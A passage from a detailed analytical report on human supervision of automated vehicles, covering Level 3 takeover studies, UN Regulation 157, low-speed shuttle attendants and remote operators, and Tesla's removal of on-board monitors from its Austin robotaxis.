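The results were much worse when drivers had to supervise the car and got no warning. In an earlier experiment with the same lane-changing car, 76 people supervised a nearly perfect driver assistance system for half an hour, and about a third crashed into the object in their lane even though they had been looking towards it. In interviews afterwards, those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with it. Making drivers keep their hands on the wheel did not help. Some of the drivers who took over from Level 3 automation had been far less attentive beforehand, but it was clear from the takeover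 request that they now had to drive.

These results look better than those from simulators, where drivers have typically reacted late and swerved or braked more violently after automation. Real motion and real danger may explain part of the difference. Pipkorn also points to the timing of the takeover request. In a typical simulator study, the request comes when the obstacle is already visible, with about seven seconds left, so the driver is still putting down the phone when a manual driver would already be steering. On the test track, drivers had time to put the phone down before the obstacle appeared.

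That explanation is convincing, but it also limits what the good results show. The experimenters had placed the dummy themselves, so they could issue a request before it came into view. A car's map gives it similar advance information about a motorway exit, but not about a breakdown that the lorry ahead suddenly swerves round. If the car relied on its driver to avoid the breakdown, it would recreate on a real road the conditions of the simulator studies with the worst results. A Level 3 system therefore has to handle sudden hazards by itself.

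### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) largely follows this division of work. It sets approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the system must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

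The timing of a take-over request depends on the reason for it. For a planned event, such as an exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does not respond. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

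The system keeps driving after it issues a takeover request. It must immediately suspend any film or game on the car's own screens, though it cannot do this on a phone, and it must strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not take over, the minimal risk manoeuvre may begin 10 seconds after the request at the earliest, or immediately after a severe failure. The car then switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Depending on its capabilities, it stops in its lane or moves somewhere safer, such as the hard shoulder.

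The distances involved grow quickly with speed. If v is the speed in metres per second, the car covers at least this distance between the request and a complete stop when nobody responds and it does not slow down in the meantime:

distance = 10v + v² / (2 × 4)

At 60 km/h this is about 200 metres, and at 130 km/h about 520 metres.

The system must also check throughout the trip that the driver can respond. It issues a take-over request if the driver leaves the seat or unfastens the seat belt. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, have confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver, and issues a take-over request if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds. These checks should detect a driver who has fallen asleep. A driver absorbed in a game will usually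 pass them, which Level 3 is designed to allow, so "available" in the regulation means awake and in position, but not necessarily aware of what is happening outside.

### Is ten seconds enough?

Allowing drivers ten seconds roughly matches the time people need to switch the system off, but it leaves little margin. The slowest drivers in Gothenburg took up to 10 seconds, even after short spells of automation and plenty of practice. If a driver is slow to respond, the system keeps driving and eventually stops the car, so a slow response is not the greatest danger. Stopping in a motorway lane is risky, but less so than having nobody in control.

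A driver who responds quickly may be in more danger. Someone who presses the buttons after four seconds is in charge from that moment but, if the Gothenburg timing applies, may not be watching the road normally for another 11 seconds. In that time, the car travels about 180 metres at 60 km/h and 400 metres at 130 km/h. A longer countdown would not help, because the driver can end it at any time.

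The regulation is more consistent in ensuring that drivers' hands are ready than that their eyes are. A driver who uses the off switch must have control of the steering, which a carmaker can ensure by putting the switch on the wheel. The system must check that the driver is attentive only if the driver ends the automation by taking hold of the wheel, not if the driver uses the switch. A driver could therefore switch the system off without looking at the road, as some of the Gothenburg participants did.

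Pipkorn suggests preventing this by using driver monitoring to keep the automation on until the driver has looked ahead. In the Chalmers article, Pipkorn also proposes that the system should preferably remain responsible for safety for some time after the driver takes over. Using driver monitoring is simple, and the cameras already exist. Extending the system's responsibility would address more of the problem but would make it harder to say who was driving during a crash.

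The 10-second rule seems adequate for traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, but the case for it is much weaker at 130 km/h. The Gothenburg road study took place at 70 or 80 km/h and the test-track drivers went no faster than 70 km/h, so these results don't show how well people regain control at 130 km/h.

### Driving assessors who kept watching

Drivers can also take back control faster if they keep some attention on the road even when they are allowed to look away. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) describes eight Dutch driving assessors who did this. The assessors, who normally train driving examiners, travelled through real traffic jams in a modified Renault Espace and described their thoughts aloud.

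The design was further from ordinary driving than the one in Gothenburg. The participants sat in the back, behind a partition, and watched the road ahead on a screen. Their steering wheel copied the movements of the real one but did not control the car, which a professional drove from the front. They had read beforehand that this was a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, so they had good reason to think a late response could not cause a crash. The paper reports no response times.

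Even so, the assessors kept checking the mirrors and the traffic. They took back control 43 times without a request, in some cases because the system left such a long gap in front that other drivers might lose patience. When a request came without a visible reason, they looked for one and sometimes wondered what they had missed. Stating the reason in the request could save drivers part of that search.

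The wider conclusions are less well supported. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, sorted the transcripts into themes using a prompt that asked for "human requirements during transitions of control". Four of its five themes were then labelled as requirements. Other models produced similar results, but they were given the same prompt, so its wording may have influenced all of them. Thinking aloud about traffic also keeps people's attention on it. One assessor attributed his alertness to professional habit, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues warn that average drivers may trust the system too much.

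They propose that candidates should show they can actively supervise the system before they are allowed to use Level 3. This makes sense as a test of skill, since anyone taking over in traffic needs to check the mirrors and know which mode the car is in. But requiring supervision in everyday use would defeat the purpose of Level 3, because a driver who must keep watching is back in the Level 2 role. The month-long studies of driver assistance also suggest that this watchfulness would fade.

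### Level 3 cars on sale, and their withdrawal

Very few car owners have had access to a Level 3 system. Honda offered the first in March 2021, when it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan with a system for congested expressways. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 95 km/h. BMW offered Personal Pilot in the 7 Series from 2024, also for slow motorway traffic in Germany.

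Drive Pilot went on sale in the United States in late 2023, the first system of its kind there, according to Dnistran in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), and that owners paid $2,500 a year on top of the hardware cost. Drivers had 10 seconds to respond to a request to take back control, according to the trade site EVMagz.

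*Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (electrive, 2026) and similar articles reported in January 2026 that the revised S-Class would not include Drive Pilot. EVMagz, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, attributes the decision to high costs, technical complexity and limited demand. BMW also dropped Level 3 from that year's facelift of the 7 Series. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global (2026). Stellantis had already shelved its Level 3 system, AutoDrive, in 2025.

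None of these companies gave drivers' failure to take over as the reason, so the withdrawals are poor evidence that people cannot take back control. But frequent take-over requests did make the product less valuable, because they left owners little time to read. S&P Global mentions regular deactivation among the reasons early Level 3 systems disappointed customers. Carmakers can reduce the number of requests by widening the conditions in which the system works, but drivers will then have their attention off the road for longer before each one.

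The commercial cars should have produced better evidence than any of the experiments. UN Regulation 157 requires each car to store data about exchanges of control between the system and the driver. Those records could show how quickly paying customers responded after months of use, and how often a car had to stop because the driver did not respond.

Mercedes-Benz is developing a later Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), according to WardsAuto. In the meantime, American buyers of the revised S-Class can get what the company calls a "Level 2++" system, which again requires the driver to supervise.

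## Attendants on low-speed automated shuttles

Trials of low-speed shuttles have produced some of the clearest data on how often and why a supervisor steps in. A shuttle drives the same short route many times a day, so its log shows repeated interventions at the same awkward junction or overgrown tree. The supervisor, a trained attendant, reports the reason for each switch to manual driving, and the operator's records add the time, place and speed.

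Low speed also leaves the attendant more margin for error. On the assumptions used for the Tempe crash, a vehicle travelling at 12 mph (19 km/h) needs about 10 metres to stop, compared with 59 metres for Uber's car. Often the shuttle has already stopped by itself and the attendant only has to get it moving again. *Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator* (Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl, 2024) reports on three German trials in which researchers rode along. Only 7 to 15 per cent of the events they recorded were time-critical.

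Shuttle logs therefore provide good evidence of how often automation gets stuck and what a person then does, but little evidence about quick reactions. Like the Tempe records, they omit hazards that the supervisor failed to notice.

### One shuttle on a university campus

In the second half of 2023, the company Beep ran a Navya shuttle at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. Golchin, Grandhi and colleagues (2024) analysed its sensor logs and the attendants' reports in *UNC Charlotte Autonomous Shuttle Pilot Study*. The 2.2-mile (3.5 km) route had seven stops and four sets of traffic lights, and the shuttle shared it with cars, buses, cyclists, e-scooters and golf carts. Its top speed was 12 mph, and it averaged about half that.

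The shuttle completed 825 trips and carried 565 passengers. Golchin and colleagues also report that 64 trips had no riders, but this cannot be right, because the other 761 trips would have needed at least 761 passengers.

| Cause of the switch to manual driving | Number | What the attendant did |
|---|---|---|
| Junction with traffic lights | 119 | Drove through so that the shuttle did not stop at a green light |
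| Other road users | 49 | Drove round a nearby vehicle |
| Vegetation | 24 | Drove past overgrown branches |
| Lost mobile or positioning signal | 21 | Drove until the signal came back |
| Blocked stop | 18 | Drove into or out of the stop |
| Obstacle in the path | 13 | Drove round it |
| Fault or error code | 9 | Drove to the next safe stopping place |
| Object in a priority zone | 9 | Drove round it |
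| Other | 5 | Dealt with bad weather, for example, or left the approved route |

These causes add up to 267, the figure Golchin and colleagues use for their percentages, but their stated total is 244, which matches their monthly table. The 23 extra disengagements are all technical or signal problems. Traffic lights would remain the leading cause even if all 23 belonged in that category, so the discrepancy does not change the main finding.

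Both totals are probably too low, because the researchers discarded disengagements recorded more than 50 feet (15 metres) from the route and those caused by signal loss outside intersections.

The trouble at traffic lights came from a radio link between the signals and the shuttle. When the link failed, the shuttle would have stopped at a green light, so the attendant drove it through by hand. *Arlington RAPID Autonomy Insights Report* (2021), a series of monthly reports on May Mobility's on-demand shuttles in Texas, describes camera-based software that treated a light as red whenever it failed to detect the colour, so attendants had to take over there too. Anyone who could see the light could have solved either problem, and a more reliable link or camera would have made the attendants' help unnecessary.

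Vegetation was even easier to deal with. The university trimmed branches along the Charlotte route in August, and disengagements from environmental causes fell from 28 in July and August to 10 over the next four months.

The disengagement log also leaves out the hours when the shuttle was not running. Beep suspended service 59 times, most often because the shuttle lost satellite positioning or its battery was too low. Four suspensions happened because of problems with the attendant, including one illness and one late arrival. In August the shuttle ran for only 76 per cent of its scheduled hours.

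### What "90 per cent automated" leaves out

The Charlotte shuttle drove itself for most of its time in service. The monthly median was about 95 per cent in July, 90 per cent from September to November and 85 per cent in December. These percentages do not show how close the shuttle was to running without an attendant.

Suppose a shuttle runs for six hours a day and gets stuck once behind a parked van, and its attendant takes ten seconds to steer round it. The shuttle is automated for 99.95 per cent of its running time, but without the attendant it would stay behind the van until the van's driver came back.

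The percentage measures how long a person drove, but whether the shuttle needs a person depends on how often it gets stuck and what would happen if nobody helped. These measures can move in opposite directions, as the records from Charlotte, Arlington and the German trials show.

| Trial | Automated share of driving | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotte, July 2023 | About 95% | 47 in 85 trips |
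| Charlotte, November 2023 | About 90% | 28 in 166 trips |
| Bergedorf, Hamburg | 91% | 30 an hour |
| Lauenburg, near Hamburg | 87% | 23 an hour |
| HafenCity, Hamburg | 74% | 6 an hour |
| Arlington, July 2021 | 86% | One every 0.37 km |
| Arlington, August 2021 | 84% | One every 0.2 km |

In Charlotte, the month with the highest automated share had more than three times as many interventions per trip as November. In Arlington, interventions became almost twice as frequent between July and August, although the automated share barely changed.

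The Bergedorf shuttle had the highest automated share of the three German vehicles and needed help about every two minutes. The German shares in the table exclude time spent standing still. Attendants often only cleared the shuttle to continue at a junction or after braking abruptly, which takes very little time. The researchers observed only about three and a half hours of rides in Bergedorf, so the rate is uncertain, but the difference from HafenCity is large.

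Intervention counts can also mislead because they may include routine actions. May Mobility counted an intervention whenever an attendant shifted into park at a passenger stop or the car reached a place where the company required manual driving, such as an unprotected left turn. These made up almost a third of the 14,219 interventions in June 2021. Charlotte's rate of about one every 11 km therefore doesn't show that its shuttle was 30 times as capable as Arlington's cars.

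Attendants also drive by hand in situations the automation could have handled. In Arlington they took over near construction cones to give passengers a smoother ride, and drove manually back to the office at the end of a shift because the dispatch system did not send the cars there. The automated share for June was 68 per cent, or 80 per cent after May Mobility excluded the manual-only zones and diversions round construction. The higher figure covers only the parts of the service where the company expected automation to work.

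Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, used a faster and more capable system than the low-speed shuttles. Its five cars had Mobileye's Level 4 technology and drove on public roads at up to 60 km/h, without fixed routes. Ruter's *Adapting Autonomous Vehicle Technology for Public Transport in Norway* (2025) describes human intervention as necessary only in rare cases, such as crossing a double line to pass an illegally parked car. Yet Kollektivtrafikkforeningen's *Mobilitet til lunsj* (2026), a presentation from Norway's public transport association, reports 72 per cent automated driving over 4,300 trips. Both statements could be true if safety drivers often took over from caution or courtesy, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether they did.

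### What attendants do besides driving

Researchers interviewed five attendants in the Bavarian towns of Kelheim and Kronach and spent 12 hours on board with three of them. Their paper, *Understanding Operator Influence in Automated Urban Shuttle Buses* (2022), describes the attendants as part driver, part technician and part psychologist. The companies running the shuttles told the researchers that attendants drove by hand about half the time.

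Much of the attendants' remaining work involved dealing with people outside the shuttle. The shuttle averaged about 3 mph (5 km/h), so cars queued behind it in narrow streets. Many drivers would not overtake until the attendant waved them past. Others overtook and cut in so closely that the shuttle made an emergency stop. Attendants also asked motorists not to park in its path and explained that its sensors would treat a badly parked car as an obstacle.

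Most passengers inside the shuttle were tourists on their first automated ride, and some were anxious. One attendant would ask them whether it was their first time on the autonomous bus and then add "me too". Passengers wanted to know why the shuttle had stopped, so attendants had to understand the technology well enough to tell them. Attendants also made sure people wore seat belts, because the shuttle often braked abruptly.

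When something went wrong, the attendant cleaned a sensor, cleared away a small obstacle or reported a fault to the manufacturer. After steering round an obstacle, the attendant had to use a joystick to return the shuttle to its programmed path, because it could resume only from the exact position. Attendants said they did this by experience.

Passengers noticed only part of this work. Of the 40 people who answered the researchers' questionnaire, 55 per cent thought the attendant's main role was to provide information. About two-thirds said they would ride without an attendant, although nearly half considered the attendant's presence important. The sample was small, and some people who said they would ride without an attendant might not do so in practice.

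Holo, which ran shuttles in Ski, near Oslo, tried to record such work systematically. *Human Actions Tracking* (Fridberg, 2022) presents Holo's logs of manual actions, classified by type, duration and cause. The logs cover a few days in July 2021 and six full shifts in a later round. Holo separated planned actions from the rest, which would be useful in any trial because a planned stop and a software failure need different remedies.

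Fridberg concludes that a car without a safety driver needs new ways to handle customer service, help passengers feel safe, assess comfort and run the operation efficiently. It also needs a replacement for the driver's feedback, which helps improve the software. In the later Oslo trial, safety drivers tagged every notable issue or change in the car's behaviour, according to UKi Media & Events' *Holo in Oslo*.

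Roadside cameras can record some of what attendants notice. Pokorny (2022), in *Video-observations*, examined 956 passes by the shuttles in Ski and selected 193 that involved other road users or odd shuttle behaviour. In 40 of these, the shuttle reacted badly, usually by stopping too hard, too early or for no good reason. At junctions where the shuttle had priority, car drivers failed to give way in half the relevant situations, probably because they had learned that the shuttle was slow and would yield. Pokorny chose the locations partly because staff had reported problems there, so these rates are likely to be higher than the route's average.

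Attendants did all this in workspaces not designed for them. In the three German trials, developers had added the controls later, expecting the job to disappear soon. Schrank and colleagues interviewed nine attendants and heard complaints about constant standing, aching legs and controls out of reach. In Lauenburg, the attendant steered with a games controller worn round the neck. One attendant in Bergedorf wanted more breaks because knowing they might have to intervene at any moment was constantly stressful.

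The number of interventions does not measure that strain. Attendants in HafenCity intervened least often but reported the highest mental effort, at 79 on a scale of 0 to 150, compared with 55 at each of the other sites. They usually worked in pairs, with one person driving and the other looking after passengers. Uber, by contrast, had given Vasquez the jobs of two people.

### Two industrial sites with nobody on board

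Europe's largest project of this kind, SHOW, ran from January 2020 to September 2024 with a budget of €30 million. According to UITP's *SHOW Supporting Automation in Public Transport* (2026), a July report by the international public transport association that coordinated the project, 72 vehicles carried more than 166,000 passengers at 24 sites. Only two sites, both industrial, carried passengers without anyone on board to supervise the shuttle.

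One was a campus of the aerospace company ArianeGroup in Les Mureaux, near Paris. The transport company Transdev ran three EasyMile shuttles there in dense traffic from October 2022 to November 2023. Remote supervisors worked on the same site, so help was close by.

The other was a logistics site in Escrennes, where the operator Beti ran two EasyMile shuttles from June to October 2024. The 2 km route had three stops and spared employees some of the 10 to 15 km they walked each day for work. Beti's supervisors watched the shuttles from a centre 400 km away. They could not do everything from that distance, so Beti developed procedures for the logistics company's staff to handle basic start-up and shutdown routines.

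The Escrennes service carried more than 3,000 passengers with 98.7 per cent reliability. UITP does not define reliability or say how often the remote supervisors had to help. The result shows that people could run the service remotely, but without that number it does not show how many shuttles each supervisor could look after. The job was also easier than on a city street, because many passengers were employees who regularly used the same short route and the site's managers had some control over its traffic.

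Thousands of robotaxis already carry passengers on open city streets in China and the United States. UITP nevertheless concludes that using Level 4 technology on open roads "remains a distant goal", and its roadmap places full driverless deployment between 2040 and 2050.

The main explanation is the type of vehicle UITP was judging. SHOW ended in 2024, and UITP found that SHOW's vehicles were often not robust enough for daily public transport. Many shuttles of that generation follow a programmed path, sometimes called a virtual rail, and need a person to steer them round anything blocking it. A robotaxi can plan a new path round a double-parked van, although its company still employs remote staff for situations it cannot resolve. UITP recommends admitting "non-European" driving technology under common security standards, which suggests that it sees part of the gap as regional.

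Another obstacle was that Madrid and Turin could not get permits for their planned passenger services on open roads, because there was no formal procedure for granting them. "A distant goal" is therefore a fair description of the shuttles SHOW tested and the rules it worked under, but it poorly describes what automated vehicles can do in 2026.

Experience with robotaxis does not fully carry over to shuttles, though. Ruter points out that American and Chinese robotaxi services focus on individual, commercial rides, whereas its own service is shared public transport. A shuttle may carry strangers, including people who need help getting on or who feel unsafe without staff. Better driving software would prevent most of the interventions in the Charlotte log, but it would not help these passengers board or feel safe.

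### Which tasks can move to a remote centre

The attendant has to watch, speak, do things by hand and react very quickly. A remote worker can do some of these much more easily than others.

| Task | Can someone do it remotely? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a light is green or a junction is clear | Yes | Needs a good camera view and a working data link |
| Get past a parked vehicle | Often | The shuttle must be able to follow a suggested path, or the link must support remote driving |
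| Explain a stop or calm a passenger | Usually | Somebody has to answer promptly |
| Enforce seat belts and other rules | Partly | Staff can watch and speak but cannot step in |
| Wave other drivers past | Hardly | Other road users cannot see the remote worker |
| Clean a sensor or clear a branch | No | Needs someone on the spot |
| Brake for a hazard that the software missed | No | The delay leaves too little time, so the shuttle must do it |

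Under this division, a remote worker with a clear camera view could probably have handled the 119 disengagements at Charlotte's traffic lights. Another 89 involved vehicles, blocked stops or other obstacles that the attendant had to steer around. For these, a remote worker might only need to give permission if the shuttle could plan its own detour, but would have to drive it remotely if it followed a virtual rail.

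The 21 cases of signal loss are harder to judge because Golchin and colleagues combine lost positioning and lost mobile data in one category. If only the positioning failed, a remote worker could still see through the shuttle's cameras. If the mobile connection failed, the remote centre might lose contact with the shuttle just when it needed help. The shuttle would then have to reach a safe stop by itself and wait for someone to arrive.

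In the Bavarian study, people preferred a human assistant on a screen or a hologram to a robot or a chatbot as a replacement for the attendant. Communicating with drivers outside the shuttle is harder. Exterior displays could show them what the shuttle is about to do, but German rules on vehicle lighting restrict many of the designs, according to the study. Faster shuttles would also reduce the queues that make so much waving necessary.

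Physical tasks do not require an attendant in every vehicle, since one mobile worker could cover several shuttles. UITP recommends certified training for both remote supervision and field intervention. How well this works depends on how long a stranded shuttle can safely wait. On a logistics site, an employee may be a short walk away. A shuttle blocking a narrow street at rush hour needs help much sooner, and the technician may have to get through the traffic it is holding up.

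Remote supervisors also need better tools than some have had. Fox and Martelaro (2025), in *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*, studied attendants and remote staff at a company running shuttles in several US cities. The remote staff monitored multiple shuttles and often needed more than ten windows open. Critical alerts appeared only as a visual cue in one tab of one program, so someone busy with another shuttle could easily miss them.

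The emergency call button on board connected passengers to a support centre overseas, not to these supervisors. The shuttles' diagnostic data did not always reach the remote centre, and staff sometimes resorted to sending photographs through messaging apps to work out what was wrong, which might not be possible with nobody on board.

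## Tesla's removal of on-board supervisors from its Austin robotaxis

A shuttle attendant can take the controls when the vehicle gets stuck. In Tesla's first robotaxis in Austin, Texas, employees sat in the front passenger seat, without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla later moved its supervisors out of the cars, and the staff who now help a stuck robotaxi usually do so from an office.

### Fourteen months from launch to empty front seats

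The service began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). It was initially a pilot for invited riders, and every car carried a safety monitor.

On 22 January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced robotaxi drives "with no safety monitor in the car". Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, added that these were a few cars in a larger fleet that still had monitors. Videos then showed other Teslas following the cars without monitors. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* reports that Joe Tegtmeyer, who shot one of the videos, guessed that Tesla was using a "chase car" for validation. Some reporters concluded that the monitors had moved to the car behind. SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* points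 out that Musk's wording did not rule this out and that Tesla had not explained why other cars were following the robotaxis.

The change seems to have reached the whole Austin service in August. For this, IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) cites the founder of Robotaxi Tracker, a site that relies partly on reports from the public. An automatically generated summary, DoNews' *特斯拉奥斯汀Robotaxi全面取消车内安全员* (2026), gives the site's figures as 170 trips in two weeks, made in 54 cars, all without monitors. A car without a monitor on board could still have another car following it. Tesla also reported an August crash in Austin involving a Cybercab, its new two-seat robotaxi, that had a monitor on board.

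Tesla's mileage figures also suggest that most of the removal of monitors came well after the January announcement. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that in July Elluswamy put the unsupervised total at more than 380,000 miles, with "zero notable incidents". By 18 October the total was 3.1 million, including 2.1 million in Austin, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). Nearly nine-tenths of the miles without monitors were therefore driven after Tesla compiled the July figure.

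Public Cybercab rides began in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Because the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, Tesla could not easily bring back a safety driver if the software turned out to need one.

### A stop button is not a steering wheel

The monitor in the passenger seat could stop the car with a kill switch, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). The table compares that role with an ordinary safety driver's and with the later arrangements. It uses the 1.5-second reaction time assumed for the Tempe crash.

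| Supervisor's position | Stopping the car | Steering it | View | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the wheel (safety driver) | Brake pedal | Yes | The road, from the driver's seat | About 1.5 seconds, plus time to judge whether the car will react |
| Front passenger seat | Kill switch | No | The road, from the other side | Similar, if the switch is within reach |
| Following car | Unknown | Unknown | The back of the robotaxi and part of the road ahead | Unknown |
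| Remote office | No direct braking while the car is driving normally | Only after the car has almost stopped | Delayed camera images | Too late for a sudden hazard |

None of these people sees exactly what the software has detected. A person in the car can check the central screen, which shows the vehicles and pedestrians the car has recognised, but must look away from the road to do so.

A monitor can respond to a hazard only by stopping the car, which is sometimes the wrong response. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) will clip the corner of a parked lorry 40 metres ahead unless it moves 30 centimetres to the left. After a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, 13 metres remain. A safety driver can avoid the lorry with a gentle turn of the wheel. If a monitor triggers a stop, the car hits the lorry at about 26 mph (42 km/h), even with firm braking. Stopping can also create a hazard,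 for example on a railway crossing.

Engineers also learn more from a safety driver's intervention than from a press of a stop button, because the record shows what the driver did next, including the path they chose, rather than only that someone objected.

Electrek (2026) describes two crashes in which the monitor's lack of controls mattered. In July 2025 a robotaxi would not move forward, so its monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator drove the car into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

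In both cases, the person who could see the obstacle directly had no steering wheel, while someone else was steering remotely. The kill switch may not have helped much. At 8 mph, a monitor who reacts in 1.5 seconds and triggers firm braking needs about 6 metres to stop the car, and a car turning towards a kerb may have less room. A shuttle attendant would have manually driven the vehicle past the obstacle.

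Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes the monitors in these crashes as "behind the wheel". This conflicts with other accounts of where monitors sat, and a monitor behind the wheel would have had little need for a remote driver.

### Tesla's reply to Senator Markey

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff may do, how often they do it, how long the connection takes and which crashes they contributed to. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a self-driving lorry company's reply, reprints the questions.

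Karen Steakley, Tesla's director of public policy, replied in a letter on 26 March that remote operators can advise a car, change its path or destination, and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. In rare cases they can also drive it directly, as a "final escalation maneuver" after everything else has failed. An operator can take over only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph, though Steakley also writes elsewhere in the letter that the car must be stationary first. Tesla wants this ability so it can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

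These operators, based in Austin and Palo Alto, watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when Tesla's software assigns it to them. They therefore do not replace the monitor in looking for hazards. If a robotaxi fails to detect a pedestrian at 30 mph, a remote operator may not be watching, and one who was connected could not take direct control at that speed. When Tesla removed the monitors, it left the software to prevent sudden collisions by itself and kept people to deal with cars that had already stopped.

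### Driving with a delayed picture

A remote driver sees the road as it was when the camera recorded it. The image has to travel to the office, and the steering or braking command has to travel back. During both journeys the car keeps moving under the previous command. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, it covers this extra distance:

extra distance = speed × delay

at 10 mph: 4.47 m/s × 0.3 s ≈ 1.3 metres

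at 40 mph: 17.9 m/s × 0.3 s ≈ 5.4 metres

This delay adds to the driver's reaction time. At 40 mph, a driver in the car needs about 50 metres to react and stop, and a remote driver needs about 55. If an obstacle appears 50 metres ahead, the driver in the car just stops in time, while the remote driver hits it at about 19 mph (31 km/h). Tesla's 10 mph limit rules out a collision as severe as one at 40 mph.

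Delay also makes steering harder. A remote driver who turns the wheel sees no immediate response, may turn it further, and then has to correct for turning too far. If the delay keeps changing, the driver cannot learn to allow for it.

The example uses a delay of 0.3 seconds because *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay this long can make remote driving dangerous. Other companies reported average one-way delays of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. Tesla gave no figure, although it was the company whose reply described driving cars remotely at up to 10 mph.

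By August 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes under remote control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. Besides the fence and the barricade, remote drivers hit a tree stump in Houston, a parked SUV in Dallas at about 0.4 mph, and a dumpster in an Austin alley at about 1 mph. At 1 mph, a car travels 13 centimetres during a delay of 0.3 seconds, which could be all the clearance between a dumpster and a utility pole. But the delay may not have caused any of these crashes, since a camera that shows the gap poorly or a misjudgement by the driver could produce the same result.

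### Crash counts and uncertain mileage

Tesla reported 14 crashes in Austin from the launch to mid-January 2026, all before it announced cars without monitors. Tesla had not published its exact mileage for the period, so journalists calculated the crash rate from estimated mileage. In February, they extrapolated from the roughly 700,000 paid miles through November in Tesla's results to 800,000 by mid-January (Fortune, 2026). A January estimate used only about 500,000 miles through November, according to Carscoops.

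| Estimate | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, through November | 9 | 500,000 | About 55,000 |
| February 2026, through mid-January | 14 | 800,000 | About 57,000 |
| January's crashes with the mileage used in February | 9 | 700,000 | About 78,000 |

In the third row, a different mileage figure makes the rate for the same nine crashes almost a third lower. Paid miles also exclude trips without a paying passenger, such as drives to a pick-up point, but a crash on one of those trips still counts. Even if the mileage were exact, 14 crashes are so few that chance alone leaves a range of about 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash.

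The comparison with human drivers is even weaker, because companies must report many minor contacts that drivers would never mention to the police. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) compares Tesla's rate with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which makes the robotaxis look almost nine times worse. Carscoops roughly estimates that human drivers crash once every 200,000 miles, including unreported crashes, which reduces the ratio to about 3.5. The 17 robotaxi crashes reported up to March 2026 happened at an average of 5.9 mph, according to EVWire, and in several another road user hit a stationary Tesla. Tesla's presentation to Swedish regulators made a similarly mismatched comparison, but in the company's favour.

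Critics argued that the crash rate was especially bad because every car had a monitor who could stop it. The monitors probably did prevent some crashes, so the rate, like Tesla's figures for supervised FSD, measures the car and its supervisor together. Tesla has not published how often the monitors intervened.

For the cars without monitors, Tesla reports no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in 3.1 million miles. It estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes and 0.52 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over that distance. At those rates, zero injury crashes would be very unlikely, but zero collisions with pedestrians or cyclists would occur about 59 per cent of the time, so the record provides almost no evidence about the cars' safety around pedestrians and cyclists.

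The injury count includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact, so comparing it with the human estimate is fair only if that estimate follows the same rule. The total also leaves out miles driven with monitors on board, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December, but it was unclear whether that figure included supervised driving.

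### What Tesla treated as a trade secret

Steakley's letter does not answer four of Markey's questions. In them, Markey asked how often remote staff step in and how often this changes the car's plan; how long the connection takes; which crashes or near misses involved remote staff; and what internal policies apply, including the number of cars per operator. Steakley wrote that answering "certain aspects of other inquiries" would reveal trade secrets. By then, two robotaxis had crashed under remote control, in July 2025 and January 2026.

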